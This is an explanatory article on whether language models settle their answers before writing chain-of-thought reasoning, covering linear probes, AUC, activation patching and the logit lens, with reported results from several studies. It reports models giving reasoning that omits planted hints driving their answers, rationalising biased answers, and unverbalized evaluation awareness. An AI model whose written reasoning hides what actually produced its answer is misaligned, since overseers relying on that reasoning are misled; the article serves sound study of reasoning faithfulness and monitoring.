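# Testing whether a language model settles its answer before it writes its reasoning, and whether faithfulness training changes that

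## What it means for an answer to exist before the reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time, with each piece depending on everything before it. Given a hard question, most current models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they state an answer. This often improves accuracy, and people who oversee these systems can read the reasoning, but it may not show how the model reached its answer. The numbers computed inside the network may already contain the answer, in some form, before the first word of reasoning appears. The reasoning may then depend on that answer instead of producing it. Anyone who can run a model on their own machines can record those numbers and check them for the answer.

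### Positions, layers and the residual stream

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token has a position in a single sequence that contains the question, then the reasoning, then the answer. At every position the model holds a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model). In a forward pass, the vector goes through a stack of layers, and each layer reads it and adds something to it. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one position and one layer is called an activation. The model uses the top layer's activation at the latest position to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs another forward pass.

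Two kinds of component do the adding. Feed-forward components work on a single position. Attention moves information between positions, and it only looks backwards, so position *t* can draw on positions 1 to *t* and on nothing later. Leaving out some rescaling, the activation *h* at position *t* and layer *ℓ* is

*h*(*t*, *ℓ*) = *h*(*t*, *ℓ*−1) + attention over *h*(1, *ℓ*−1), …, *h*(*t*, *ℓ*−1) + feed-forward at *t*

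In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the prompts end with "Let's think step by step:", so the last token before the reasoning is the colon. The colon's first-layer activation depends only on the tokens up to and including the colon. The second layer reads only first-layer activations at those positions, so it depends only on the same tokens, and the same argument applies to each later layer. Rewriting or deleting the reasoning would therefore leave every activation at the colon unchanged. If the model's eventual answer can be read from the activations at this pre-reasoning position, it is an early answer, independent of the written reasoning.

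This guarantee applies in only one direction. Later positions do read the colon's activations, so those activations can shape the reasoning and therefore be used to predict it. The accuracy of that prediction is limited because models usually pick tokens partly at random. Cox and colleagues sampled this way, which means the same question, with identical activations at the colon, can lead to two different answers. When that happens, the model was only leaning toward an answer at the colon and had not settled on it.

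### A question for one pass and a question for several

The sentence "Lionel Messi shot a free throw" is implausible because Messi plays soccer and free throws belong to basketball. Judging it requires recalling two facts and comparing them, which a model's layers can do in one pass. Cox and colleagues gave two-option questions of this type to five models with roughly 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Without written reasoning, the models got 66% to 80% right, where guessing would give about 50%. With written reasoning, they scored 7 to 11 percentage points higher. One pass is therefore enough to answer many of these questions, but not all.

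Multiplying 62 by 79, by contrast, takes a final step that depends on earlier results. The school method calculates 62 × 9 = 558 and 62 × 70 = 4,340, then adds them to get 4,898. Within a pass, a result produced at a high layer is available only to the layers above it, and there may be few of those left. Writing "558" into the text removes this limit, because the number enters the next pass as an input token and every layer can work on it.

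How much written reasoning matters depends on the model. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-397B answered 90.6% of the paper's multi-digit multiplications correctly with no written reasoning, when the prompt included ten solved examples. Models of 8 or 9 billion parameters are far weaker. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 35% to 76% for three of them on two-digit problems, even when they wrote out the full long multiplication. Small models like these, which most experiments on early answers use, usually need written steps to solve 62 × 79.

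### Readable, influential, or independent of the text

The remark that a model "had already decided" can mean three things of increasing strength.

In the weakest sense, an answer exists before the reasoning if someone with access to the activations at a pre-reasoning position can predict the final answer better than chance. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. Cox and colleagues' probes predict the answer well for the sports questions. For problems that need several steps, the early answer may be missing altogether. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) probed a 4-billion-parameter model on a synthetic puzzle and, at the end of the prompt, recovered the final answer 17.8% of the time, against a chance rate of 18.0%.

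A probe can find an answer in a model's activations even if the model never uses it. Suppose the activation at the colon encodes the mismatch between Messi and free throws, and a probe reads "implausible" from it. If the model then writes down the two facts and draws its conclusion from that text, erasing the early signal would not change the answer. In the multiplication example, the last digit of the product follows from 2 × 9, and its rough size from 60 × 80. A probe could detect both at the colon even if the model then works out the product entirely from its written lines.

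Experiments on addition show something similar, though at positions inside the written calculation. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes that read the carried digit from a 7-billion-parameter model's activations, then replaced the activations just before the relevant column with those from a problem with the opposite carry. In 64 test pairs, the model never produced the full answer that the swapped carry implied. The model may not use the carry in the form the probe reads, or the swap may have been in the wrong place, a possibility Dalton leaves open.

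The next claim is that the early answer influences the final one, so that changing the first would change the second. This influence can operate entirely through the written reasoning. Cox and colleagues steered a model towards "plausible" by adding a vector to its activations while it wrote. In one run, the model stated that Messi is a basketball player and concluded from this false premise that the sentence was plausible. They added the vector at every token after the prompt, so the example shows how steering can affect the answer through the text, but does not prove that a change at the colon alone would have been enough. Similarly, when multiplying 62 × 79, an early estimate of about 4,900 might lead a model to reject a written sum of 5,898 and add again. The estimate would then have changed the final answer through a correction that a reader could see in the text.

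The strongest claim is that the early answer affects the final one without going through the written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two paths, one from the prompt through the CoT to the answer and one directly from the prompt to the answer. A model takes the direct path if it writes that Messi plays soccer and that free throws belong to basketball, then answers "plausible". Some of Cox and colleagues' steered runs ended this way, with true premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them.

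Hong and colleagues tested for the direct path in multiplication by changing one written partial product slightly, for example from 558 to 561, and letting the model continue. A model that adds the written partial products should then answer 4,901. If it still answers 4,898, it did not get the answer by adding them. They then trained a probe on the outcomes. Based on the probe's classifications, Qwen3-8B wrote partial products that matched its final answer but did not derive the answer from them in 23.6% of problems, compared with 15.8% for Gemma 2 9B.

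Those percentages include plain addition errors, because Hong and colleagues count every result other than the exact expected sum as recall from memory. Their probe also reads the activation just before the sum, well into the reasoning. A model could compute the product directly from the question at that point, without having held an answer at the colon. Finding a direct path therefore does not establish that the model had an early answer.

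### Three senses of "faithful"

People usually call reasoning faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) separates three narrower questions that the word tends to combine.

Temporal faithfulness concerns whether the model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable. The test is to stop the model partway through its reasoning, tell it to answer, and find the earliest step at which it answers correctly. Everything after that step is surplus. If a model can judge the Messi sentence immediately, all of its reasoning is surplus. A small model multiplying 62 by 79 may need every line up to the sum.

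Reasoning is logically faithful if its premises entail the answer, which a reader can check from the text alone. For example, "558 + 4,340 = 4,898" is logically faithful, but "558 + 4,430 = 4,898" is not, even though 4,898 is the correct answer to the multiplication problem.

Reasoning is causally faithful if the written steps produced the answer, but reading the text alone can't show this. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that a consistent chain of three expressions looks the same whether the model worked through it or reached the answer first and wrote the steps afterwards. Telling the two cases apart requires altering the middle expression and checking whether the last one changes accordingly.

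Reasoning can be faithful in any one of these senses and fail in another. Parekh and Goyal point out that a valid proof followed by a long restatement is logically sound but temporally unfaithful, while a short invalid proof can be temporally faithful but logically unsound. Hong and colleagues found mismatches in both directions between the logical and causal senses when they tested multiplication. Some coherent products did not lead to the answer, and they also report that in 26.2% of problems Llama-3.1-8B derived its answer from the written partial products but misstated their sum.

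Post-hoc reasoning belongs with the causal sense. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines it as reasoning generated after the conclusion has already been established. The paper warns that order is weak evidence of causation, because text that comes before an answer need not have caused it. The same caution applies to an early answer. Reasoning is post-hoc only if the answer is fixed in advance and the text plays no part in determining it, and a successful probe cannot establish both conditions.

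### Why an early answer can be harmless

Reasoning that is post-hoc in the full sense may still describe the model's process correctly, as Lanham and colleagues note. If a model recalls in one pass that Messi plays soccer and that free throws belong to basketball, and then writes those two facts down, the text accurately reports work already done. The answer and the explanation both come from the same facts. In other cases, the model already has an answer but does new work in the text. A model with a good guess at 62 × 79 can still carry out the multiplication, and it can drop the guess if the written result disagrees.

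Resistance to errors can be read the same way. Suppose a researcher inserts "Messi is a basketball player" into the model's reasoning and asks whether a given sentence is plausible. The model can follow the inserted premise and call the sentence plausible, or ignore the premise and call it implausible. Cox and colleagues observe that we should perhaps prefer the second response from a model trained to be helpful and honest, although it counts as unfaithful because the answer no longer follows from the written reasoning. A test that rewards following that reasoning would therefore penalize the model for a correct answer.

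An early answer does harm when it is wrong or when it rests on something the written reasoning leaves out. Hong and colleagues added misleading hints to exam questions. When the hint drove the answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B acknowledged it only 23% to 29% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling every such omission unfaithful, because any short narrative must leave out most of what a network computes. On multi-hop questions, they found that many of the flagged chains were faithful by other metrics, more than half of them in some models. Their objection to the word "unfaithful" is fair, but an overseer who wants to know why the model gave a wrong answer needs to know about the hint, and omitting it matters more than omitting a fact the model recalled along the way.

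### Cutting and corrupting the text

Before anyone probed for early answers, the standard evidence came from editing a model's reasoning and checking whether its answer changed. Lanham and colleagues ran such tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model with eight multiple-choice tasks. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence, and also removed it entirely, asking for an answer each time. In the inserted-error test, they had another model rewrite one sentence to contain a mistake, let the assistant continue reasoning from there, and asked for an answer again.

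The results differed widely by task. On two sets of grade-school science questions and one of elementary science, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra word problems it did so more than 60% of the time. The two tests ranked the tasks almost identically. How much the answer depended on the reasoning was a poor predictor of how much the reasoning improved accuracy. A set of logic questions ranked second for dependence, yet the reasoning raised accuracy on it by only one point. Larger models depended on the reasoning less on most tasks, and in a separate set of addition problems, models depended on it less when the sums were easier. One would expect both patterns if the models could answer more of the questions in a single pass. The size pattern came from one family of proprietary models, and *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* tested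 whether it holds for others.

Lanham and colleagues say their main limitation is that they had no independent view of the model's internal process. A correct answer after all the reasoning is removed shows that one pass is enough when the model has to answer immediately. When the model reasons first, the pass at the colon only has to produce the first word of the reasoning, and it may do so without computing the answer. The inserted-error test is also ambiguous, because an answer that survives the error may have been fixed from the start, or the model may have corrected the mistake later in the reasoning or gone back to the question at the end.

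A changed answer is also hard to interpret. Cox and colleagues edited models' reasoning in two ways on questions about anachronisms. In every model, replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of correct answers, while substituting a misleading argument changed more than half. So a misleading argument can change a model's answer even when the model didn't need its own reasoning to reach it. The dots themselves can probably change answers too. On the sports questions, they changed 52% of Gemma 2 9B's correct answers, about what random guessing would produce, although the same model scored 78% when asked to answer without reasoning.

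### Training for faithfulness

Faithfulness training is any training meant to make the CoT report, or carry, the computation that produces the answer. In Hong and colleagues' method, for example, a probe estimates whether the model really adds the partial products it has written for a problem such as 62 × 79, and a separate check determines whether the written arithmetic is coherent. Training then rewards the model for correct answers and for agreement between the probe and the check. Agreement can rise because the model starts to add the numbers it has written, or because the text changes to match an unchanged computation. The agreement score alone does not distinguish these cases.

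## Predicting the answer with a linear probe before the first reasoning token

To build a linear probe for an early answer, researchers collect questions that a model has already answered. They pair the activation from just before the reasoning on each question with the answer the model then gave, and look for a direction in activation space that separates one answer from the other. If the same direction also separates the answers to new questions, the answer was readable from the activations before the reasoning began. Fitting the probe takes a few lines of code, but choosing what it should predict and ruling out other explanations for a good score are harder.

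### Building and fitting the probe

Cox and colleagues first chose four tasks with two possible answers each. Besides judging the sports sentences, a model had to say whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable (Social Chemistry), and whether a statement follows from a short description of the order of three objects (Logical Deduction). Each prompt opens with four solved examples that include reasoning.

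The two answers appear as options (A) and (B), and the researchers randomised their order for every question. A model may favour one letter regardless of the question, so if "plausible" were always option (B), a probe could score well just by detecting that bias. Randomising the order and labelling each response by its meaning, "yes" or "no", prevents this. However, the probe would then miss an early answer that the model represented only as a letter.

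The model then wrote its reasoning and its answer. A program extracted the final letter and converted it to "yes" or "no". For each question, the researchers recorded each layer's activation at the colon that ends the prompt. They used 500 questions per task for training and another 500 for testing. They fitted a separate probe for each layer, because information that is missing at layer 5 may be present at layer 20.

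Their probe is a difference of means. If *x*(*i*, *ℓ*) is the activation for question *i* at the colon and layer *ℓ*, the probe's direction is

*w*(*ℓ*) = mean of *x*(*i*, *ℓ*) over "yes" questions − mean of *x*(*i*, *ℓ*) over "no" questions

Only training questions enter the two means. The score of a test question *j* is the cosine of the angle between its activation and this direction:

*s*(*j*, *ℓ*) = *x*(*j*, *ℓ*) · *w*(*ℓ*) / (|*x*(*j*, *ℓ*)| |*w*(*ℓ*)|)

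A higher score means the activation points more towards "yes".

The usual alternative is logistic regression, which models the probability of a "yes" as

P("yes") = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *x* + *b*))

Here an optimiser chooses *w* and *b* to make the training answers as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) fits one such classifier per layer to predict quantities such as the depth of nested brackets at each reasoning step. The paper trains each classifier on 80% of the examples and tests it on the rest.

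Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions. Suppose an activation had only two numbers. The first is +1 for "yes" or −1 for "no", plus noise that varies from question to question, and the second is that same noise alone. The averages for "yes" and "no" differ only in the first number, so the difference of means uses only that number, and the noise stays in its score. Logistic regression can learn to subtract the second number from the first, which cancels the noise and separates the answers perfectly.

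This flexibility makes the probe prone to overfitting. With 500 training questions and 4,096 numbers per activation, some direction will almost always separate the training questions perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that the probe works, and it has to be tested on new questions. Difference of means has no weights to tune, so it is less likely to overfit. It also produces the vector that Cox and colleagues used for steering.

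### Working out an AUC

Suppose the test set has eight questions. The model answered "yes" to four of them, and the probe scored these 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The four that it answered "no" scored 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5. Matching every "yes" score with every "no" score makes 16 pairs, and the AUC is the fraction of pairs in which the "yes" score is higher. The scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 are each higher than all four "no" scores, which accounts for 12 pairs. The score of 0.2 is higher than three of them and lower than 0.4. That makes 15 of 16 pairs, or an AUC of about 0.94.

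Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on a cut-off between "yes" and "no". With a cut-off at zero, the same probe would wrongly label the questions scored 0.4 and 0.1 as "yes" and get six of the eight right. With a cut-off at 0.45, it would get seven. AUC also isn't inflated when a model gives one answer much more often than the other. If a model says "yes" to 90% of questions, a probe that gives every question the same high score is 90% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5, since every pair is a tie and a tie counts as half.

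### Four tasks, five models

The table shows the AUC that Cox and colleagues report for the best layer in each model. The number in brackets is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the model writes reasoning instead of answering directly.

| Model | Anachronisms | Social Chemistry | Sports | Logical Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 (+4.1) | 0.996 (+2.6) | 0.924 (+9.2) | 0.688 (−0.2) |
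| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 (+0.4) | 0.996 (−1.2) | 0.956 (+11.2) | 0.878 (+24.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 (−10.4) | 0.993 (−0.4) | 0.808 (+7.8) | 0.707 (+3.4) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 (0.0) | 0.998 (−1.4) | 0.903 (+11.2) | 0.690 (+10.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 (+11.8) | 0.998 (−0.6) | 0.961 (+7.4) | 0.778 (+10.2) |

The probe's AUC ranges from 0.988 to 1.000 on Anachronisms. Even with random sampling, the answer a model gave after reasoning seldom differed from the one the probe predicted from its activation at the colon. On Logical Deduction, the AUC ranges from 0.688 to 0.878, so the probe does better than guessing but still can't predict many of the answers.

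Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the reasoning helps. Where writing it out improves accuracy, the model presumably works out its answer as it writes, so a probe has less to detect beforehand. This fits the tasks at the extremes. Averaged over the five models, reasoning adds about 1 point of accuracy on Anachronisms and nothing on Social Chemistry, and the average AUC is 0.996 for both. On Logical Deduction, reasoning adds 9.7 points and the average AUC is 0.75. The explanation fits Sports less well, since reasoning adds 9.4 points there but the average AUC is 0.91.

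Within Logical Deduction, the pattern is roughly reversed. Gemma 2 2B gains nothing from reasoning and has the lowest AUC, while Gemma 2 9B gains the most and has the highest. The smaller model's AUC is probably low because the model is bad at the task. It gets about 62% right with or without reasoning, so many of its answers may depend on slips or on the random choice of a token partway through, which no activation at the colon could predict. A low AUC can therefore come from erratic reasoning as well as from useful reasoning.

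Gemma 2 9B's results are harder to explain. It gets only 65.4% right when it answers directly, which suggests that a single pass yields little, but the probe at the colon predicts its eventual answers with an AUC of 0.878. This may be partly because the direct-answer test uses a different prompt, in which the solved examples contain no reasoning. In the test with dots, which left the reasoning in the examples, Gemma 2 9B kept 80% of its correct answers on this task, so the worked examples may help the model even before it writes anything. Some of the questions also require no deduction. In one, the description of a fruit stand states that limes are the cheapest fruit, and the statement to judge repeats this.

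On Anachronisms, reasoning raises Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy by 11.8 points, yet the probe's AUC is 1.000. The worked examples may again account for the accuracy gain. Alternatively, the probe may detect a feature of the sentence that the model then uses in its written reasoning to reach the answer.

Cox and colleagues also tested one model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, GPT-OSS 20B. Probe AUC for this model exceeded 0.9 on Anachronisms but was considerably lower than for the other models on the remaining three tasks. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models compute more of the answer in the text. That is plausible, but testing a single model can't separate the effect of reasoning training from other differences between GPT-OSS and the Gemma and Qwen models.

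### Sums that need several steps

When a task's intermediate results are all known, researchers can test more precisely what a model has computed by the time it starts writing. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used small systems of equations such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The values are always single digits, while the letters, numbers and plus or minus signs vary. The model is given three solved examples that show how to write out each step. The nine models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, solved nearly all of these problems, though the smallest struggled with the longest ones.

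The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each combination of token position, layer and variable, and each probe chose among the ten digits. They used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No arithmetic expression appeared in both sets, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising, for example, that "1 + 2" goes with "3".

For Qwen2.5-7B, the best accuracy at any position and layer before the reasoning was as follows.

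| Problem | Value | Operations needed | Accuracy before the CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | B | 0 | 100% |
| | A | 1 | 35.8% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 1 | 50.5% |
| | A | 2 | 17.9% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 1 | 50.6% |
| | B | 2 | 22.6% |
| | A | 3 | 18.1% |

Before the model starts writing its reasoning, a linear probe can fully read a value stated in the question, partly read a value one operation away, and hardly read a final answer two or three operations away. On the two-operation problem, the probes for five of the nine models predicted the final answer with exactly 17.8% accuracy, the same as always guessing the most common digit. Once the model was writing its reasoning, probes read every value the answer depended on with at least 94.7% accuracy, typically a few tokens before the value appeared in the text.

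Kudo and colleagues count a value as computed only when a probe reads it with more than 90% accuracy, and by that criterion the models had computed nothing before they began to write. This threshold hides some partial progress, since a probe could read the one-operation value in the largest Qwen model 67.4% of the time before the chain of thought. The negative result for the final answer is more secure, because the researchers used the best probe accuracy across all layers and all positions in the question, which favours finding an early answer.

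How much a model computes before it starts writing also depends on the format of the solved examples in its prompt. Kudo and colleagues repeated the two-operation test on Qwen2.5-7B with examples that gave only the final answer. The model then got 77.8% of the problems right without writing any steps, and the probe's accuracy at predicting the final answer before the output rose from 17.9% to 40.8%. The model can evidently do much of this arithmetic without writing it down, but it does less of it in advance when the examples show full working.

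Kudo and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the model uses the value of B that probes could partly read at "B = 2 + 3" in the question. They ran the model on a second problem with a different answer, copied the activations from that run for one equation and a block of four layers into the run on the first problem, and checked whether the output changed to the second problem's answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying activations from the later lines of the reasoning changed the final answer, while copying them from the question had little effect. Patching "B = 2 + 3" in the question barely changed even the written line "B = 5", which depended on the restatement of "B = 2 + 3" in the reasoning. Some other model families showed a weak link to the question.

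Together with the probe results, this is good evidence that these models work out such sums as they write. But the test covers only artificial arithmetic. It also keeps the written text fixed and examines only the next token, so it can't detect an influence that acts by changing what the model writes. As Kudo and colleagues point out, their results don't contradict the high scores on sports questions, which a model can answer from memory, and they resemble the weaker scores on Logical Deduction.

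### Choosing what to predict

Cox and colleagues trained their probes to predict the model's final answer, which is the most direct label for testing whether the model has an answer before it writes its reasoning. Kudo and colleagues used the correct value instead, which makes little difference when the model is nearly always right. Other researchers have predicted similar-sounding things, but predicting those would not show that the model already has an answer.

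In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations predict that its reasoning will succeed. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B solve mathematics problems from three collections, marked each response right or wrong, and trained a classifier on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written a single token. The classifier predicted success with 60% to 76.4% accuracy, on data balanced so that guessing would score 50%. It was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so the result doesn't show that the information was linearly readable. More importantly, a probe for success may detect only difficulty, since someone can tell that an olympiad problem is beyond them without having any answer in mind.

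Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used a probe to predict whether a planted hint would change a model's answer. They put each multiple-choice question to three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters twice, once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to one option, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If a model chose the hinted option only when the hint was present, they labelled the case "motivated". In the other cases, the model ignored the hint or would have chosen that option anyway. For two of the three hint types, they also excluded responses that openly mentioned the hint, so the probe was tested where the text revealed little about the hint's influence.

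Using activations from just before the reasoning, the probes separated motivated cases from the rest with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the model, dataset and type of hint. On the narrower task of telling motivated cases from those where the model would have chosen the hinted option anyway, they did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the complete reasoning. These non-linear probes measure similarity between activations and learn which directions matter. In most pre-reasoning comparisons, they did at least as well as linear probes.

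These results show that a hint's influence is partly predictable before any reasoning exists, which matters for monitoring. They are weaker evidence that the model has settled on the hinted option. A model is presumably easier to sway when it is unsure of the answer, so a probe that detected only uncertainty would do reasonably well. Predicting which option was hinted would be an even worse test for an early answer, because the hint is in the prompt and the model's activations can encode it whether or not the model will follow it. In one example, with Qwen3-8B and an expert's hint, a probe identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Accuracy fell close to the chance rate of 25% in the middle and rose to 95% at the end, which Mirtaheri and Belkin take as a sign that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

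Models can also be biased without a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. Some models gave the same answer to both and produced a plausible argument each time. Whether a model tended to say yes or no seemed to depend on the type of question, such as comparing the lengths of two books, rather than on the particular books.

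To see whether this bias was present before the reasoning, Arcuschin and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B to predict how often it says "yes" to each type of question. They had 29 datasets with two question types each. In turn, they left out both types from one dataset, trained on the other 28 and predicted the missing rates. Their measure was the fraction of variance unexplained:

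FVU = Σ(actual rate − predicted rate)² / Σ(actual rate − average rate)²

Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for always predicting the average. The best probe, at layer 44 on a colon in the prompt, had an FVU of 0.33, so it accounted for about two-thirds of the variance in bias.

Every question of the same type has the same label here, so the probe can't show whether the model will say yes to one pair of books and no to another. In the prompt printed in the paper, the only colon comes after the topic ("about books:") and before the question. If that is the colon used in the probing experiment, the activation there can't depend on which books the question names. The experiment supports a bias that precedes the reasoning, not an early answer to a particular question. Arcuschin and colleagues say they have not established the direction of causality, since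 rewording a question may also change which facts the model recalls.

### How a high score can mislead

When a model is usually right, a probe could predict its answers well by detecting the correct answer, even if the model settles on its own answer later. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), a study of models that reason in internal vectors instead of text, trains its probes only on runs that ended in the correct answer, so its results can't show which of the two answers the probes detect. Testing the probe on questions the model gets wrong can distinguish them. The AUC for predicting the model's answer should stay near 1 if the probe follows that answer, and fall towards 0 if it follows the correct one.

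Cox and colleagues don't report that test, but their accuracy figures allow a rough substitute. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got 67.2% of the Anachronisms questions right when it wrote reasoning, so a probe that always returned the correct answer would agree with the model only that often. Such a probe would have an AUC of about 0.67 if the errors were evenly divided between the two answers, and at most 0.84 however they were divided. The actual probe's AUC was 0.988. Unless many of the errors were responses that the program couldn't parse, the probe must have predicted the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

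A probe that predicts a model's mistakes may still be detecting only a superficial feature of the question. One Anachronisms sentence has a man talking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. If a model tends to call any sentence that mentions a modern gadget anachronistic, and reaches that verdict in its written reasoning, a probe that detects gadgets at the colon will predict its answers, right and wrong, even though the model might not have settled on an answer by then.

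To check for this, Afzal and colleagues trained a second classifier on the text of the question alone. They used BERT, an older and much smaller language model that is good at classifying text. BERT predicted success with 53.5% to 69.1% accuracy, so the question's wording could account for much of their probe's accuracy. The probe was 7.3 points more accurate than BERT for Llama on olympiad problems, but only 1.6 points more accurate for Mistral on Chinese school exercises. With 1,000 test questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller difference could easily be noise.

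The activation at the colon is computed from the text, so a text classifier as capable as the model could always match the probe, even if the model had an early answer. A simple classifier is a more informative baseline because it shows how much of the probe's score is achievable without working through the question. Cox and colleagues report no such baseline. It would be especially useful for Anachronisms, where the AUC is almost perfect and single words can reveal the answer.

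A probe can also be accurate because it has memorised its training data. To measure this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave each word in a vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019). A probe can predict these labels only by memorising them. They define selectivity as the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on this control. It indicates how much of the probe's success reflects the model rather than the probe's own capacity to memorise.

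For the sports questions, one could give each athlete a random label by coin toss, train a probe on some sentences about each athlete and test it on others. If the probe predicts the labels, it can learn a label for each athlete, and its score for "plausible" may rest partly on similar associations. Tossing a coin for each question instead wouldn't test this, because the labels of new questions would be unpredictable and any properly tested probe would score about 0.5. That version is still worth running, because a higher score would mean that test data had leaked into the training data.

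Splitting the data carefully prevents some of this memorising. Mirtaheri and Belkin kept all versions of a question in the same set. They used every question several times, with a hint for each option, so a random split would have put near-copies of the same prompt in both sets. Kudo and colleagues separated arithmetic expressions, which has the same effect.

Researchers often fit a probe at every layer and report the best one. If they choose it by its score on the test questions, as Cox and colleagues did, that score will be a little too high. With 500 test questions split evenly between "yes" and "no", a probe with no predictive power would have an average AUC of 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.026. The best of 30 independent probes like this would typically reach about 0.55. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller. It is too small to explain an AUC of 0.99,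 or even the 0.69 on Logical Deduction, but it could matter when comparing 0.69 with 0.71.

The problem is more serious for Arcuschin and colleagues' probe. They chose the best of as many as 671 combinations of layer and position, and had only 58 question types to predict. The three best layers all occurred at the same token, which is reassuring, but the FVU of 0.33 is probably too low. In either case, the solution is to choose the layer on a separate validation set, or fix it in advance, and use the test questions only once.

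None of these checks ensures that a probe works on another kind of question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applied ten probes just before the reasoning to predict whether a model would write a marker associated with recognising that it is being tested. One probe had an AUC of 0.931 on one benchmark, but its median over four benchmarks was 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. The best probe overall had a median of 0.661. Cox and colleagues trained and tested a separate probe on each task, so high scores on Anachronisms and Sports don't show that the two probes detected the same thing.

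Low scores can also mislead. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that linear probes on single tokens predicted the final answer at close to chance during the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. Attention probes, which learn to weight and combine activations from many positions, succeeded on the same task. Those probes were applied within the reasoning, where the relevant token may be anywhere, but a probe at a single position before the reasoning could miss information in the same way. If a linear probe fails at the colon, the answer may still be spread over earlier tokens of the question, or the model may encode it in a form that no single direction captures.

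## Reading the answer through the model's own vocabulary

A lens takes an activation from a lower layer and applies the model's output layer to it, which already translates activations into words. It therefore needs no answered questions to learn from, while a linear probe needs hundreds. If the question asks for Australia's capital and "Canberra" ranks first before the reasoning starts, the answer was already readable from that activation.

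### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the simplest version, the logit lens, in 2020. It takes an activation *h*(*t*, *ℓ*), applies the normalisation that the model uses after its last layer, and multiplies the result by the output matrix *W*, which has one row of weights for each token:

scores = *W* · norm(*h*(*t*, *ℓ*))

These scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that computing the logits from layer *ℓ* amounts to treating everything the later layers would have added as zero.

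Suppose an activation had two numbers and the vocabulary had three words, with output rows (1, 2) for "Canberra", (2, 1) for "Sydney" and (−1, 1) for "Australia". Many current models normalise by dividing an activation by its root mean square. If the activation at a middle layer is (7, 1), its root mean square is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, and the normalised activation is (1.4, 0.2). The score for "Canberra" is then 1 × 1.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.8. Suppose the next few layers add (−6, 6), which makes the activation (1, 7). The same steps give these scores and probabilities:

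| Word | Middle layer, (7, 1) | Later layer, (1, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1.8 (23%) | 3.0 (68%) |
| Sydney | 3.0 (76%) | 1.8 (21%) |
| Australia | −1.2 (1%) | 1.2 (11%) |

"Canberra" is the top word only at the later layer. Some researchers count an answer as readable when it ranks first, others when it is in the top five or when its probability passes a threshold. By a top-five rule, "Canberra" would already have counted at the middle layer.

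The output layer predicts the next token. At the colon before the reasoning, the next token is the first word of the reasoning, perhaps "The", so the lens may rank "The" first even when the model already has an answer. Researchers therefore often look for the answer across the whole question, or further down the ranking.

### The tuned lens and the J-lens

Lower layers don't necessarily encode words in the form that the output layer decodes. Belrose and colleagues identify two reasons. The upper layers add a vector with a nonzero average, which the logit lens leaves out, and the directions that carry information drift from one layer to the next. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model, the logit lens's average word probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of a 160-million and a 12-billion-parameter model from another family differed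 by only 0.0068 bits. In two other model families, the lens's top word in more than half the layers was often the input token at that position. This would invalidate a test for early answers whenever the answer also appears in the question.

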